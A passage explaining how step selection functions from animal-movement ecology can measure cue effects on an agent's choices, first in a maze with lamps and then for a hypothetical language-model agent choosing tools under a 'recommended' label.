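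Suppose the agent turns left at 40% of junctions when it can see a lamp on the left, and at 20% otherwise. If the lamp is on the left at every junction in the sample but visible at only a quarter of them, the agent turns left 25% of the time. The odds ratio is then 1.33 instead of 2.67, and β falls from 0.98 to 0.29.

The remedy is to use separate coefficients for lamps in view, lamps the agent has seen earlier in the run and lamps it has never seen. The coefficient for never-seen lamps should be close to zero. If it isn't, the kernel has probably left out a habit. How long an agent remembers a lamp depends on its network. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could use an agent's internal state to work out where it had been 50 to 100 steps earlier, but only in networks they had also trained to predict their own position. Their study of landmarks was limited because they couldn't log the exact positions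 of all the trees, rocks and lakes, so it is worth saving the complete map of every run.

### States that are not places

The same method could apply to non-spatial choices, because the arithmetic doesn't require the options to be locations. *A Multi-State Conditional Logistic Regression Model for the Analysis of Animal Movement* (2016) describes a step selection function (SSF) as a model of the discrete choices an animal makes at each time step.

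A hypothetical language-model agent can call a search engine, a calculator, a notebook or a program that runs code. In training, a "recommended" label usually appeared beside the tool that solved the task, so the label corresponds to the lamp. The movement kernel corresponds to the probability that the agent calls each tool when there is no label, given the task and its recent calls. In the test, the designer attaches the label to a tool at random. If the agent calls the calculator 30% of the time without the label and 45% with it, the odds ratio is 1.91 and β is 0.65. The designer should also shuffle the order of the tools, since the agent may habitually choose the first.

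Deciding what is available becomes difficult again when the agent is a language model. A maze cell has at most four neighbours, but a language model can write any text. Two searches with different queries may be quite different actions, so the choice to group them all as "search" can affect the result. There is also no obvious distance between tools, so "closer to the lamp" has no direct equivalent.

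The usual formula can also mispredict choices when some options are similar. Suppose an agent divides its calls equally between a search engine and a calculator, and the designer adds a second, identical search engine. The formula predicts a third of the calls for each tool, but a sensible agent might still use the calculator half the time. The designer can avoid this problem by keeping the set of tools the same and moving only the label.

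An agent may never face exactly the same situation twice in natural conversations, so the designer can copy a transcript up to the moment of choice and change only the label. If the model writes out its reasoning before it picks a tool, that reasoning varies between runs, so a single reading of the probabilities isn't enough. The designer then has to run each version many times and count the choices, as an ecologist would.
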